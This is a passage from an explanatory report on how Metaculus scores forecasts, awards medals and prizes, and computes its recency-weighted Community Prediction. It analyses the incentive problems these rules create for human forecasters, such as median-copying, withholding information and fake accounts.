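Relative score = log2(p) − log2(m)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and m is the median of the probabilities the other forecasters gave to it. Someone who said 80% when the median was 40% scores 1 if the event happens. Someone who copies the median or doesn't forecast scores 0.

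Metaculus introduced a way of turning these scores into prizes in April 2021. It added up each person's scores over all the questions in a tournament and calculated their "take":

take = e^score × coverage

Coverage is the share of the time the questions were open during which the person had an active forecast. Each person's prize was proportional to their take. The score in this formula uses natural logarithms, which Metaculus adopted for tournaments in April 2022. The switch did not change prizes or rankings, because e raised to the natural logarithm of a number equals 2 raised to the base-2 logarithm of the same number.

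The exponential turns the sum of scores back into a product of ratios. If a forecaster assigned the correct answer twice the probability that the median forecast did on each of three questions, for the whole time each was open, their take is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The rule comes from the Kelly criterion, a method of sizing bets so that a gambler's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. The take grows like the money of a gambler who reinvests every win.

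Metaculus (2022) illustrated the rule with an imaginary tournament of three questions and a $1,000 prize pool. The entrants were three people and a bot that copied the median whenever it was visible.

| Forecaster | Score | Coverage | Take | Prize | Prize if only the hidden period counts for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | 83% | 0.66 | $108 | $149 |
| B | 1.85 | 75% | 4.78 | $779 | $799 |
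| C | −0.89 | 67% | 0.27 | $45 | $52 |
| Bot | 0.00 | 42% | 0.42 | $68 | $0 |

The bot beats C and wins $68 without contributing anything. Metaculus calculated that such a bot would have come first in a real competition, the Trade Signal Tournament, and won about 15% of the prize money. Ten copies of it would almost certainly have won most of the money. In November 2021 Metaculus therefore began hiding the median at the start of tournament questions and counted only this hidden period towards coverage. A bot could still enter 50% while the median was hidden and copy the median later. Metaculus tested this strategy on data from two past tournaments and found that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put the bot in the bottom half.

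The median is hard to beat, so most forecasters had negative Relative scores, which many found demoralizing. The score also made Metaculus reluctant to improve the Community Prediction, because a better median would have lowered everyone's score.

The exponential concentrated the prize money among a few forecasters. A forecaster who scored 0.1 higher than a rival on each of 50 questions would finish 5 ahead and, with equal coverage, receive e^5, or about 148, times as much. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* reported that the best forecaster in a tournament had won 41% of the pool on average, and the top ten together 61%. According to Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, one person took more than 90% in some tournaments, which discouraged those who fell behind early. Metaculus had distributed more than $50,000 under this rule by March 2024, when it adopted a new one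 based on Peer scores. Most tournaments already under way kept the old rule.

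## The Baseline and Peer scores used since 2023

Since November 2023, Metaculus has compared each forecast with an even spread of probability (the Baseline score) and with the other forecasts on the question (the Peer score). It multiplies both scores by 100 because most users it surveyed preferred scores that go up to 100.

### The Baseline score

On a binary question, the Baseline score at any given moment is:

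Baseline = 100 × (log2(p) + 1)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. Each time p halves, the score drops by 100 points, so a p of 25% scores −100 and a p of 12.5% scores −200.

Because Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, the score can't go above 99.9 or below −897. The largest possible loss is about nine times the largest possible gain. Metaculus shows what this means for a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance:

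| | Says 70% | Says 80% | Says 90% | Says 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the event happens | +48 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| If it doesn't | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average to expect | +24 | +28 | +21 | −34 |

Someone who exaggerates to 99% expects the best score in the table four times out of five, but loses points on average.

Metaculus kept the log score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, and the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The Brier score, another proper rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores differ by less than 2% of the scale, while their Baseline scores are −564 and −897.

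For a multiple choice question with N options, the formula is:

Baseline = 100 × (ln(p) − ln(1/N)) / ln(N)

On a question with eight options, a forecaster who gives each option 12.5% scores 0. One who gives the right option 50% scores 67, whereas 50% on a binary question scores 0. The worst possible score with eight options is −232.

Numeric and date questions use the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer:

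Baseline = 100 × (ln(h) − ln(b)) / 2

Here h is the height of the curve and b is the height of an even spread. Metaculus sets b at 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are open, because the even spread puts 5% of the probability beyond each open end. Metaculus divides by 2 so that these scores have roughly the same average as binary ones. Doubling the height at the correct date adds about 35 points, and the possible scores run from −230 to +183.

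The Community Prediction had a Baseline score of 7.0 on the GPT-5 question. By the formula, and allowing for the nine months of zeros at the end, this means its curve at the true date was typically only about a fifth higher than an even spread.

Only the curve's height at the true answer affects the score. If two people have equally low curves at that date, they get the same score, even if one expected the event a month later and the other ten years later. Many people in the survey found this counterintuitive. Metaculus considered scores that use the whole curve and give credit for near misses, but these are more complicated, and people found them confusing for curves with two peaks. The survey showed no clear preference, so Metaculus kept the existing method.

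An even spread of probability is easy to beat. Across all questions resolved by November 2023, the average Baseline score was 13, about what someone would get by assigning the right answer a 55% probability throughout. The median on binary questions was higher, at 17, probably because a few very negative scores pulled the average down.

Baseline scores depend heavily on the questions. A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance scores 93 points if it doesn't happen, even if that outcome was obvious. On date questions, if the question writer doubles the length of the range, the same beliefs score about 35 points more, because the even spread they are compared with gets thinner. This makes it hard to compare the Baseline scores of two people who answered different questions.

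### The Peer score

To calculate a Peer score, Metaculus subtracts each other forecaster's log score from the forecaster's own, averages the differences and multiplies by 100. The average of several logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the formula is short:

Peer = 100 × (ln(p) − ln(GM))

GM is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the outcome that occurred. For two forecasters it is the square root of the product of their probabilities, for three the cube root, and so on.

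Metaculus illustrates the calculation with an imaginary five-day question that resolves Yes. Alex predicts 80% throughout, Bailey predicts 60% but withdraws after three days, and Cedar predicts 20% from the second day on.

On the second day, Alex's rivals forecast 60% and 20%. Their geometric mean is √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.346. Alex's Peer score for that day is 100 × ln(0.8/0.346), which is about 84. One day is a fifth of the time the question is open, so it adds about 17 to Alex's final score. The same calculation gives Bailey 41 for the day and Cedar −124.

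The table shows what each day adds to the final Peer score, along with the final scores and each person's coverage.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Peer | Baseline | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | +5.8 | +16.7 | +16.7 | +27.7 | +27.7 | +95 | +68 | 100% |
| Bailey | −5.8 | +8.1 | +8.1 | 0 | 0 | +10 | +16 | 60% |
| Cedar | 0 | −24.8 | −24.8 | −27.7 | −27.7 | −105 | −106 | 80% |

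(Metaculus prints slightly different totals because it adds up rounded daily figures. It also gives Cedar a Baseline score of −17 a day, but the formula gives −132 divided by 5, or about −26.)

Alex keeps the same forecast but earns more per day after Bailey leaves, because only Cedar remains for comparison. Bailey loses points on the first day for being less confident than Alex, then gains points on the next two because Cedar's forecast is much further from the truth. A Peer score depends on who else is forecasting, whereas each of the three Baseline scores would be the same if the other two forecasters had never taken part.

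The Peer scores add up to zero. Alex's score includes the difference between Alex and Bailey, and Bailey's includes the same difference with the opposite sign, so each pair cancels. This is true at every moment and therefore of the final scores. The betting part of the old points could reward everyone in a divided crowd, but Peer scores can't all be positive. Someone who expects to do worse than the others can expect a better Peer score by staying out, because time without a forecast counts as 0.

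Peer scores on binary and multiple choice questions can range from −691 to +691. A forecaster gets the maximum, 100 × ln(999), by giving the right answer 99.9% when all the others give it 0.1%. An earlier version of Metaculus's scoring page listed the limits as ±996, which is the same calculation with base-2 logarithms. The limits on numeric and date questions are ±408, which implies that Metaculus halves Peer scores there, as it does Baseline scores.

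### Why the Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score

Metaculus also calculates a Peer score for the Community Prediction, comparing it with all the individual forecasters. Their Peer scores average 0, but the Community Prediction's is usually positive, partly because a combined forecast has less noise and bias than most individual ones and updates more often.

The other reason is that one very low probability lowers a geometric mean much more than a median. On the second day of the example, the median of 80%, 60% and 20% is 60%, while the geometric mean is 46%. The Community Prediction's Peer score for the day is therefore +27. If the question had resolved No, the three probabilities for the right answer would have been 20%, 40% and 80%. The median and the geometric mean would both have been 40%, so the Community Prediction would have scored 0.

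The Community Prediction's Peer score can be negative if most forecasters are confidently wrong. If two people say 10%, one says 90% and the event happens, the median is 10%, the geometric mean is 21% and the Community Prediction scores −73.

The Peer score only compares forecasters with each other, so the Community Prediction can have a positive Peer score and still be inaccurate. If three forecasters give the right answer probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%, the Community Prediction's Peer score is +7, but its Baseline score is −332. The same could happen on AI questions if forecasters share a mistaken view of how fast the technology will develop.

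The Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score, so a person who copies it can usually get one too. When a reader raised this problem in 2023, Metaculus agreed that someone who always copied the Community Prediction would also build up a high Baseline total. Staff replied that the hidden period reduced the problem and that they would watch how people behaved.

### Averages over time and early resolution

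These scores apply to a single moment, and Metaculus averages them over the planned life of the question. In one example, a forecaster makes no forecast on the first day of a five-day question, gives 40% on the second, and raises this to 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The question resolves Yes, so the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. In practice, Metaculus uses exact times instead of whole days.

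Averaging encourages people to start early and keep their forecasts up to date, which is useful to anyone who reads the Community Prediction before the question closes. It also penalizes people with good judgment who don't have time to follow the news.

Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as 0 and calls this truncation. It suggests thinking of every day as a separate question with a fixed weight, which an early resolution must not increase. Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice of leaving the days after an early resolution out of the average.

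Metaculus illustrates the effect with the example of Alex, who has a performance review this week and sees a 20% chance of failing it and losing the job immediately. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of losing the job at the end of the year. The chance of losing it at some point is 20% + 80% × 5%, or 24%.

An honest Alex says 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. An Alex who wants to game the score says 99% this week and 5% afterwards. These are their Baseline scores:

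| | Chance | Honest, no truncation | Gaming, no truncation | Honest, with truncation | Gaming, with truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses job this week | 20% | −106 | +99 | −2 | +2 |
| Loses job at end of year | 4% | −328 | −324 | −328 | −324 |
| Keeps job | 76% | +92 | +80 | +92 | +80 |
| **Average** | | **+36** | **+68** | **+56** | **+48** |

Only the first row changes. Without truncation, the best number to enter for the first week would be about 93%, even though Alex believes 24%, because that week makes up the whole score if Alex fails the review and only one fifty-second of it otherwise. With truncation, entering 24% gives a better average score than entering 93%.

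Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that Good Judgment Open, a rival of Metaculus, instead stopped its average at the resolution. In their example, an event had a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and no chance of happening in the rest of the year, and a forecaster would have got the best expected score by entering 74%. They found that early forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office had been too high, as this incentive would suggest, but they doubted that anyone had inflated them deliberately.

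Many forecasters dislike truncation because it shrinks their scores when they are right. They often prefer retroactive closure, which moves the closing date back to before the event and so removes the zeros. Metaculus permits this only if the timing has no bearing on the answer. For instance, whether a rocket launch succeeds hardly depends on which day the weather permits it. An early election is different, because the governing party may call it when it expects to win. Some older questions have retroactive closure clauses that break this rule, and Metaculus ignores those clauses.

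### Being right early on a question about 2040

Truncation has a large effect on long-running AI questions. Suppose the question "Will X happen before 2040?" opens at the start of 2027 and closes thirteen years later. The table shows the Baseline scores of three people who never change their forecasts.

| Forecast | Score at each moment if X happens | Final score if X happens at the end of 2028 | Final score if X doesn't happen before 2040 |
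|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +85 | +13 | −232 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −232 | −36 | +85 |

The person who said 90% gave an excellent forecast for two years but scores 13 points, because the other eleven years count as 0. The person who said 10% loses 36 points instead of 232. Dividing the final score by the share of the planned time that had passed, here two thirteenths, shows how good a forecast was while the question was open.

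The same forecast would have earned the full 85 points on a question asking whether X would happen before 2029. Forecasters who expect fast AI progress can therefore earn far more from short questions if they are right. Truncation encourages them to forecast honestly on the long question but gives them little reward for working on it.

Truncation also can't change when people receive their scores. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2040, a correct forecast that it will may earn points in 2028, but a correct forecast that it won't can't earn them until 2040. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on another site, CSET-Foretell, who noted that a Yes on one question would soon bring a lot of points, while a No was likely to take five years to bring any, and by then "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

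Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, worked out what an impatient forecaster should do. In a simple version of their model, an event can happen early or late, and the forecaster values an early score 1 + r times as much as a late one. If q is the total probability that the event will happen and e is the probability that it will happen early, the best number to enter is:

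(q + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

Hoga and Lehmann derived this for the Brier score, and the log score gives the same formula. A patient forecaster has r = 0 and so enters q. If a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and cares twice as much about an early score as a later one, their best entry is 58%. The scoring rule is still proper, but this forecaster is no longer trying to maximize the score itself.

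Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus by comparing 202 people's forecasts on two groups of binary questions. The first had 775 questions with a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. The second had 798 questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land route between Russia and Crimea before 2024. When these forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on questions with a fixed date, but only 17.1% of the time on questions with a deadline. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for the subjects of the questions and compared each person's forecasts on one type of question with their own forecasts on the other.

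Impatience is one plausible explanation. People may also overestimate how often things change, and most questions with a deadline ask about a change. Adjusting for subjects such as politics or technology wouldn't remove that bias. AI accounted for only about 3% of the forecasts on questions with deadlines, so the gap on AI questions could be larger or smaller. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that forecasts of the form "before 2040" are somewhat too high.

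The reverse can seem true if one checks only resolved questions. In 2029, a "before 2040" question will have resolved only if the event has happened or, in a few cases, been ruled out. A forecaster who says 90% on ten such questions might by then have two successes and no failures, even if the other eight events never happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured this distortion in Metaculus data from August 2024. Only 35 of the 2,018 resolved questions had a planned resolution date after that month. Including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

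### Spot scores

A spot score uses the same formula as the Baseline or Peer score but counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. By default, this is when the hidden period ends and the Community Prediction appears. Anyone with a forecast at that time has 100% coverage, and everyone else has 0%.

If the chosen moment in the five-day example were the end of the second day, Alex would have a spot Peer score of 84, Bailey 41 and Cedar −124. Bailey's withdrawal a day later would not affect these scores. On the question about 2040, the person who said 90% would get a spot Baseline score of 85 if the chosen moment came soon after the question opened and X happened in 2028.

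Metaculus proposed a ranking based on spot scores in 2023 to reward judgment without making people follow the news every day. With the default timing, forecasters also can't copy the Community Prediction, because they haven't seen it yet. But a spot score gives them no reason to update their forecasts afterwards, so it would be a poor basis for a combined forecast that readers consult for years.

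Spot scores suit short contests better. In its first contests for bots, Metaculus opened each question for 24 hours and scored only the forecast standing at the close. It kept the Community Prediction hidden, so bots couldn't copy it despite the later scoring time. Metaculus also relied mainly on spot Peer scores and head-to-head scores when it compared bots with Pro Forecasters. The scoring time can be much later than the default on other questions too. Metaculus' *What will be the ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), which compared the best bot with the top five participants in a forecasting contest, was open for two months and had its spot scoring time on the closing date.

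## How scores become ranks, medals and prize money

Metaculus adds up people's scores to rank them, gives medals to those near the top and divides tournament prizes by a formula that uses Peer scores. Each score is proper on a single question, but the way Metaculus combines the scores can affect which questions people answer, what they tell their rivals and how much risk they take.

### The four leaderboards

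Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes two leaderboards for accuracy and two for other contributions:

| Leaderboard | What determines the rank |
|---|---|
| Baseline Accuracy | The sum of a person's Baseline scores |
| Peer Accuracy | The sum of a person's Peer scores, divided by their total coverage |
| Comments | The h-index of upvotes on a person's comments |
| Question Writing | The h-index of forecasters on a person's questions, counted in tens |

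Baseline Accuracy favours people who answer many questions, while Peer Accuracy favours those who study a few closely. Peer Accuracy divides a forecaster's total Peer score by their total coverage. A question adds 1 to coverage if they forecast it from beginning to end, and 0.5 if they join halfway through. Metaculus treats any total coverage below 30 as 30. Someone with a total Peer score of 600 on 20 fully covered questions therefore gets a ranking score of 20 instead of 30, and someone with a single lucky score of 200 gets about 7.

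Metaculus arrived at this rule by trial and error. When it ranked people by their simple average score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. In the version it launched in 2023, Metaculus gave anyone with fewer than 40 questions a score of 0 for each question they were short.

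That version still took a plain average, which discouraged people from joining a question late. Suppose someone averages +20 on 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and does just as well from then on. The late start halves their score on that question to +10, and their average drops to 19.8. Since 2024, Metaculus has divided the total score by total coverage rather than by the number of questions, so this person's average stays at 20.

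Metaculus ranks commenters and question writers by h-index, a measure from academic publishing. A person has an h-index of 10 if ten of their comments have at least ten upvotes each. One comment with 100 upvotes gives an h-index of 1, and 50 comments with two upvotes each give an h-index of 2, so a high rank requires many comments with many upvotes each. For question writers, the index uses the number of forecasters on each question divided by ten, so 200 forecasters count as 20.

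### Medals

The top 1% on a leaderboard get gold medals, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. For the accuracy medals, Metaculus bases these percentages on the number of people who made a forecast on any public question in the period. If 5,000 people did so, there would be 50 gold, 50 silver and 150 bronze medals. Staff and moderators can't win medals for what they did while in those roles. Metaculus also awards medals for tournaments.

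Metaculus awards Comments and Question Writing medals annually. For accuracy medals, it separates long-range from short-range forecasting by grouping questions into periods of 1, 2, 5, 10 or more years. Each question belongs to the shortest period that contains both its opening date and its planned closing date, and it must resolve within 100 days of the period's end. A question that resolves early stays in its original group, so people who expect events to happen soon gain no early advantage.

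A profile also ranks a person's medals against everyone else's. Metaculus gives 10 points for a gold medal, 4 for a silver and 1 for a bronze, and halves the points each year. After four years, a gold medal is worth 0.6 points, less than a new bronze. Someone who stops forecasting slips down this ranking quickly, though the profile still shows their best rank ever.

### How Metaculus chooses Pro Forecasters

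Metaculus recruits most of its paid Pro Forecasters from the top of a combined ranking. The ranking averages people's results on the Peer Accuracy, Baseline Accuracy and Comments leaderboards over several periods, with the most weight on Peer Accuracy. Candidates need good results on all three leaderboards, at least 75 resolved questions, forecasts in several subject areas and a year of experience.

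Clients want to know the reasons for a forecast, so Metaculus also looks for clear comments and a willingness to disagree politely. These criteria give ambitious forecasters a financial reason to explain their forecasts in public, but the 75-question rule favours those who work on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus also sometimes recruits people who built their record elsewhere.

### The tournament rule since March 2024

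A person's rank in a tournament depends on the weighted sum of their Peer scores, with 0 for any question they skip. Most questions have a weight of 1. Metaculus typically changes the weight when a question's outcome is closely tied to that of others in the tournament. If S is a person's sum, their prize is:

prize = pool × S² / (total of S² for everyone with a positive sum)

Anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. Suppose three people enter a tournament with 20 equally weighted questions and a $1,000 pool:

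| | Average Peer score | Sum | Sum squared | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +30 | 600 | 360,000 | $900 |
| Eli | +10 | 200 | 40,000 | $100 |
| Farah | −40 | −800 | not counted | $0 |

If the prizes were simply proportional to the sums, Dana would get $750 and Eli $250.

Now suppose Dana joins halfway through and answers only ten of the questions, just as accurately as before. Dana's sum falls to 300. Eli is compared only with Farah on the other ten questions and scores 33 on each, for a total of 433. Dana's prize drops to $324 and Eli's rises to $676. In a large tournament, one person's absence hardly changes the rest of the pool, so a forecaster whose sum is halved earns about a quarter of the prize they would have won. Sylvain calculated that someone who misses the first tenth of a tournament gets 81% of what they would otherwise have won. Under Metaculus's earlier exponential rule,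 someone who joined halfway through got about 39%.

Metaculus considered making prizes proportional to the sums, but in tests on past tournaments everyone got a very small share. The old exponential rule concentrated the money too much. With squared Peer scores, the best forecaster in past tournaments would have won 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the old rule. Peer scores also work better here than Baseline scores, because five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow would double a typical good forecaster's squared Baseline total but leave Peer totals unchanged.

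In one Metaculus contest for AI forecasting, the winner scored 3,833 and received $4,477, while the runner-up scored 3,424 and received $3,572. Because scores are squared when prizes are calculated, a score 12% higher earned 25% more money.

Squaring each forecaster's summed scores makes the prize rule slightly improper. The average of a squared sum equals the variance of the sum plus the square of its average, so a forecaster can raise their expected prize by taking risks. Ignoring negative sums adds to this incentive, because a forecaster whose sum is already below zero loses no prize money if it falls further.

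The size of the effect depends on how many points a person already has. Suppose one question remains, everyone else says 50% and a forecaster believes 70%. If their own result hardly affects the total of all the squares, these entries give the highest expected prize:

| Sum from the other questions | Best entry for someone who believes 70% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
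| 3,000 | 71% |

Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and the lower rows support this. Forecasters still have a reason to gamble in a short tournament, or near the end of a long one if they have few points.

### Copying the Community Prediction

Copying the Community Prediction is an easy way to get good scores. Sempere and Lawsen proved a version of this in 2021 for sites that add up Brier scores relative to other forecasters. Someone who knows nothing about a question never does worse by entering the average forecast than by skipping the question, because the average forecast's Brier score is never worse than the forecasters' average Brier score. The proof doesn't carry over exactly to Metaculus, which uses a median and log scores, but the Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score, so copying it usually scores better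 than skipping the question.

Metaculus's main remedy for copying is to hide the Community Prediction when a question opens, by default for two or three days and on some tournament questions for weeks. The current prize rule no longer gives this hidden period extra weight, but it squares forecasters' points, which partly makes up for the change. If the Community Prediction is hidden for the first fifth of every question, a copier who waits for it loses a fifth of their points and about 36% of their prize.

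Hiding the Community Prediction at the start of a long question does little to stop forecasters from scoring well by copying it later. A three-day hidden period covers less than 0.1% of a ten-year question. On the GPT-5 question, the Community Prediction earned a Peer score of 59.2, and someone who copied it every day once it appeared could have scored nearly as much.

Sempere and Lawsen suggested scoring any question a person skips as if they had entered the community median, so that copying the median would earn exactly as much as skipping. Metaculus still gives 0 for skipped questions. In 2023, Metaculus staff mentioned an accuracy measure that leaves out forecasts at or very near the Community Prediction. This would also exclude forecasts from people who did their own research and happened to agree with the crowd.

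### Keeping information back

Forecasters who share what they know give up Peer points. Someone who says 80% while everyone else says 50% earns points at a rate of +47 if the event happens. If they post the decisive evidence and the others move to 80%, the rate falls to 0.

One of the top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Sempere and Lawsen also found that five of the top ten commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and only one commented on more than 21%. These low rates may reflect a reluctance to share, but writing comments also takes time, and Sempere and Lawsen did not compare the top ten with forecasters who had nothing to gain from silence.

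Sempere and Lawsen worried that if generous forecasters help rivals who don't reciprocate, the less generous ones will rise to the top. With enough money at stake, people might even post false information. On the prediction market PredictIt, shares in a Michigan senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 after a dubious polling firm published a survey showing the singer Kid Rock ahead. But Sempere and Lawsen didn't think misleading comments were an urgent problem on forecasting sites.

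Metaculus first tried requiring comments. Its Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which started in December 2020, required at least three from anyone who wanted a prize in the second or third round. This rule could produce comments, but it gave forecasters no reason to share their best evidence.

Since then, Metaculus has mostly paid for comments or given them public recognition. It introduced Comments medals in 2023 and a weekly list of the six top comments in August 2025. The weekly ranking gives 40% of the weight to upvotes, 40% to votes from readers who changed their minds and 20% to votes on the key factors the comment identifies. The Metaculus Cup, a series of general tournaments that began in 2025, has a separate prize pool for the ten best comments. Metaculus stops paying a commenter once their winnings reach $750. It can reward a well-argued comment even if the forecast turns out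 wrong.

In February 2026 Metaculus tested paying people for information according to how useful it was. *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* (Hickman, 2026) invited participants to publish links between related questions. For each person who did, Metaculus would run a bot that forecast using their links and compare it with a bot that had none. The better a person's bot performed, the more of the $5,000 they could win. This avoids a weakness of upvotes, which can go to comments that convince readers without being useful.

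These awards partly answer the complaint because they reduce the incentive to stay silent. But a forecaster who shares a valuable fact still loses an advantage and might not win a comment prize.

Sempere and Lawsen proposed a more thorough solution, in which each person's reward depends on both their own accuracy and that of the combined forecast. Forecasters would then earn money directly by posting a decisive fact. But the funder can't know the total cost in advance. If the funder divides a fixed sum instead, as Metaculus does, the forecasters are competing again.

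### Gambling, easy questions and fake accounts

When only the top few places win prizes, forecasters may do better by standing out than by being accurate. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numeric questions and 31 entrants, one of whom knew the true probabilities. This perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when misstating the uncertainty on two of the questions. The advantage of distorting a single question shrank considerably after about ten questions. But in a simulation with 30 questions and 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster reached the top five only about 10% of the time, while some less accurate forecasters, whose errors made their scores more variable, each had about a 15% chance.

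The Forecasting AI Progress tournament based its prizes on rank. The person in first place across all three rounds would get $7,500, the one in fifth place $1,500 and the one in sixth place nothing. The current rule largely removes the incentive to gamble that such prizes create, because everyone with a positive total score has a claim to some of the money and a slightly higher score earns slightly more. But Metaculus has not paid prizes below $50 since June 2025, so someone on course for $45 still has a reason to gamble.

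Medals have much sharper thresholds. A person just outside the top 1% may value a gold medal far more than the second-best result they would get by forecasting honestly. Sempere and Lawsen suggested keeping winners anonymous to weaken such incentives. Metaculus instead displays medals on profiles and hopes that people will "include their medals in their resume". This makes accuracy more rewarding, but it also gives people more reason to make risky forecasts.

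Another complaint was that averages encourage people to avoid some questions. Suppose everyone else gives an event a 5% chance, and a forecaster with a Peer average of +20 is certain it won't happen. Entering 0.1% would correct the crowd but score only +5, which would lower the forecaster's average. Metaculus acknowledged the problem in 2023 and considered letting people choose in advance which questions would count. Dividing by coverage fixed the penalty for joining late but did not remove the incentive to skip such questions. Tournaments don't have this problem because Metaculus adds up the scores, so a +5 raises the forecaster's total.

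Sempere and Lawsen also warned that a forecaster could open a fake second account and enter terrible forecasts on it to make the first account look better. For example, when a forecaster and 20 others say 50% and the fake account says 0.1%, the forecaster's Peer score is +30 if the event happens and −3 if it doesn't. The other 20 get the same benefit, so the trick works best on questions that few rivals answer.

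Under Metaculus's rules (2025), anyone who enters a competition more than once faces disqualification, and winners must provide proof of identity or tax forms when asked. This makes it hard for one person to collect two prizes. But an account used only to lose never has to claim a prize, so catching it depends on Metaculus noticing the pattern.

### Questions that close in decades

If an AI question opens in 2027 and closes in 2060, forecasters who correctly expect general AI to arrive late may have to wait 33 years for their score. A prize would have to be large to make up for the delay. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 2060 is worth about $20 in 2027, even if Metaculus is certain to still exist to pay it.

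Medals have the same problem on a smaller scale. Metaculus planned to keep the GPT-5 question open from March 2023 to May 2026. If Metaculus's five-year periods don't overlap, as its examples suggest, the planned closing date was less than five months too late for the 2021–2025 group, so the question belongs to a ten-year group. It resolved in August 2025, but forecasters may have to wait until after 2030 for the medal. A question that closes in 2060 also doesn't count towards the 75 resolved questions that a Pro Forecaster needs.

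Forecasters are also under little pressure to keep long-range forecasts up to date. On a 33-year question, Metaculus by default waits more than three years before automatically withdrawing a forecast.

Each round of Metaculus' Forecasting AI Progress tournament included long-range questions that would resolve only after the prizes had been paid. Forecasts on these questions did not affect the rankings, but entrants had to answer them to qualify for a prize. This gave entrants a reason to enter a forecast but no financial reason to think carefully about it. The organisers said in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that these might be the most important questions for understanding the future of AI, and they also wanted data on how accuracy changes with the time horizon.

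The same tournament offered the Dreyfus Prize, $6,500 for the five best essays on the long-term future of AI. In August 2025, Metaculus similarly offered $5,000 for comments in its AI Pathways Tournament. Judges can reward good reasoning without waiting decades for the outcome. But they can only reward arguments that seem good now, and if they share a mistaken view of AI with the forecasters, the prizes may reinforce it.

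Metaculus has set aside prize money for questions that take a few years to resolve, so forecasters know a prize exists, though they must wait for it. It reserved $10,000 in its Biosecurity Tournament for questions about 2032, and $8,000 in a tournament on data from Our World in Data for three-year questions, to be paid in 2027, according to Sylvain.

Other changes reduce forecasters' work, though they still have to wait for a question to resolve to learn their score. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* had a $10,000 prize pool and counted only the forecasts standing on 17 January, so entrants could ignore the questions for the rest of the year. In 2023 Metaculus suggested ranking people by the forecast they had in place 10% of the way through a question's lifetime. For the question about 2060, that would be in 2030, and a forecaster would need to do the research only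 once.

People who write long-running questions are rewarded much sooner. If a question attracts 200 forecasters every year, its writer gets credit for all 200 in each year's Question Writing ranking, however far away the answer is.

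## How the Community Prediction is calculated

Forecasters have little reason to return to a question that stays open for decades, so the Community Prediction may combine this week's forecasts with others that are years old. It weights each forecast by its rank in order of age, not by the forecaster's track record.

### The recency weights

On a binary question, Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction in four steps:

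1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest).
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.72.
4. Sort the forecasts by probability and add up their weights, starting from the lowest probability. The Community Prediction is the forecast at which the running total reaches half of all the weight.

The last step gives the weighted median. Suppose five people forecast whether an AI company will release its next model this year, and after the third forecast, the company hints at a release date.

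| Number | Forecast | e^√n | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 20% | 2.72 | 9% |
| 2 | 30% | 4.11 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 5.65 | 19% |
| 4 | 70% | 7.39 | 25% |
| 5 (newest) | 60% | 9.36 | 32% |

The forecasts, from lowest to highest, are 20%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 70%, so the unweighted median is 30%. Adding up the weights in the same order gives 9%, 29%, 43% and 75% after the first four forecasts. The total passes half at the fourth forecast, so the Community Prediction is 60%. It is higher than the unweighted median because the two people who forecast after the hint have more combined weight than the three who forecast before it.

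The weighted median still limits the effect of an extreme forecast. If the newest forecaster had said 99% instead of 60%, the Community Prediction would have been 70%.

When a question has only two or three forecasts, their order makes no difference. With three, the newest has 45% of the weight, so any two outweigh the third and the Community Prediction is always the middle forecast. With two, Metaculus seems to take a simple average. In its example, Alex forecasts 80%, Cedar forecasts 20%, and the Community Prediction is 50%, whereas a strict weighted median would always pick the newer forecast.

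In larger crowds, most of the weight belongs to a small group of recent forecasts:

| Forecasts | Weight of the newest | Weight of the oldest half | Newest forecasts needed to outweigh all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 3 |
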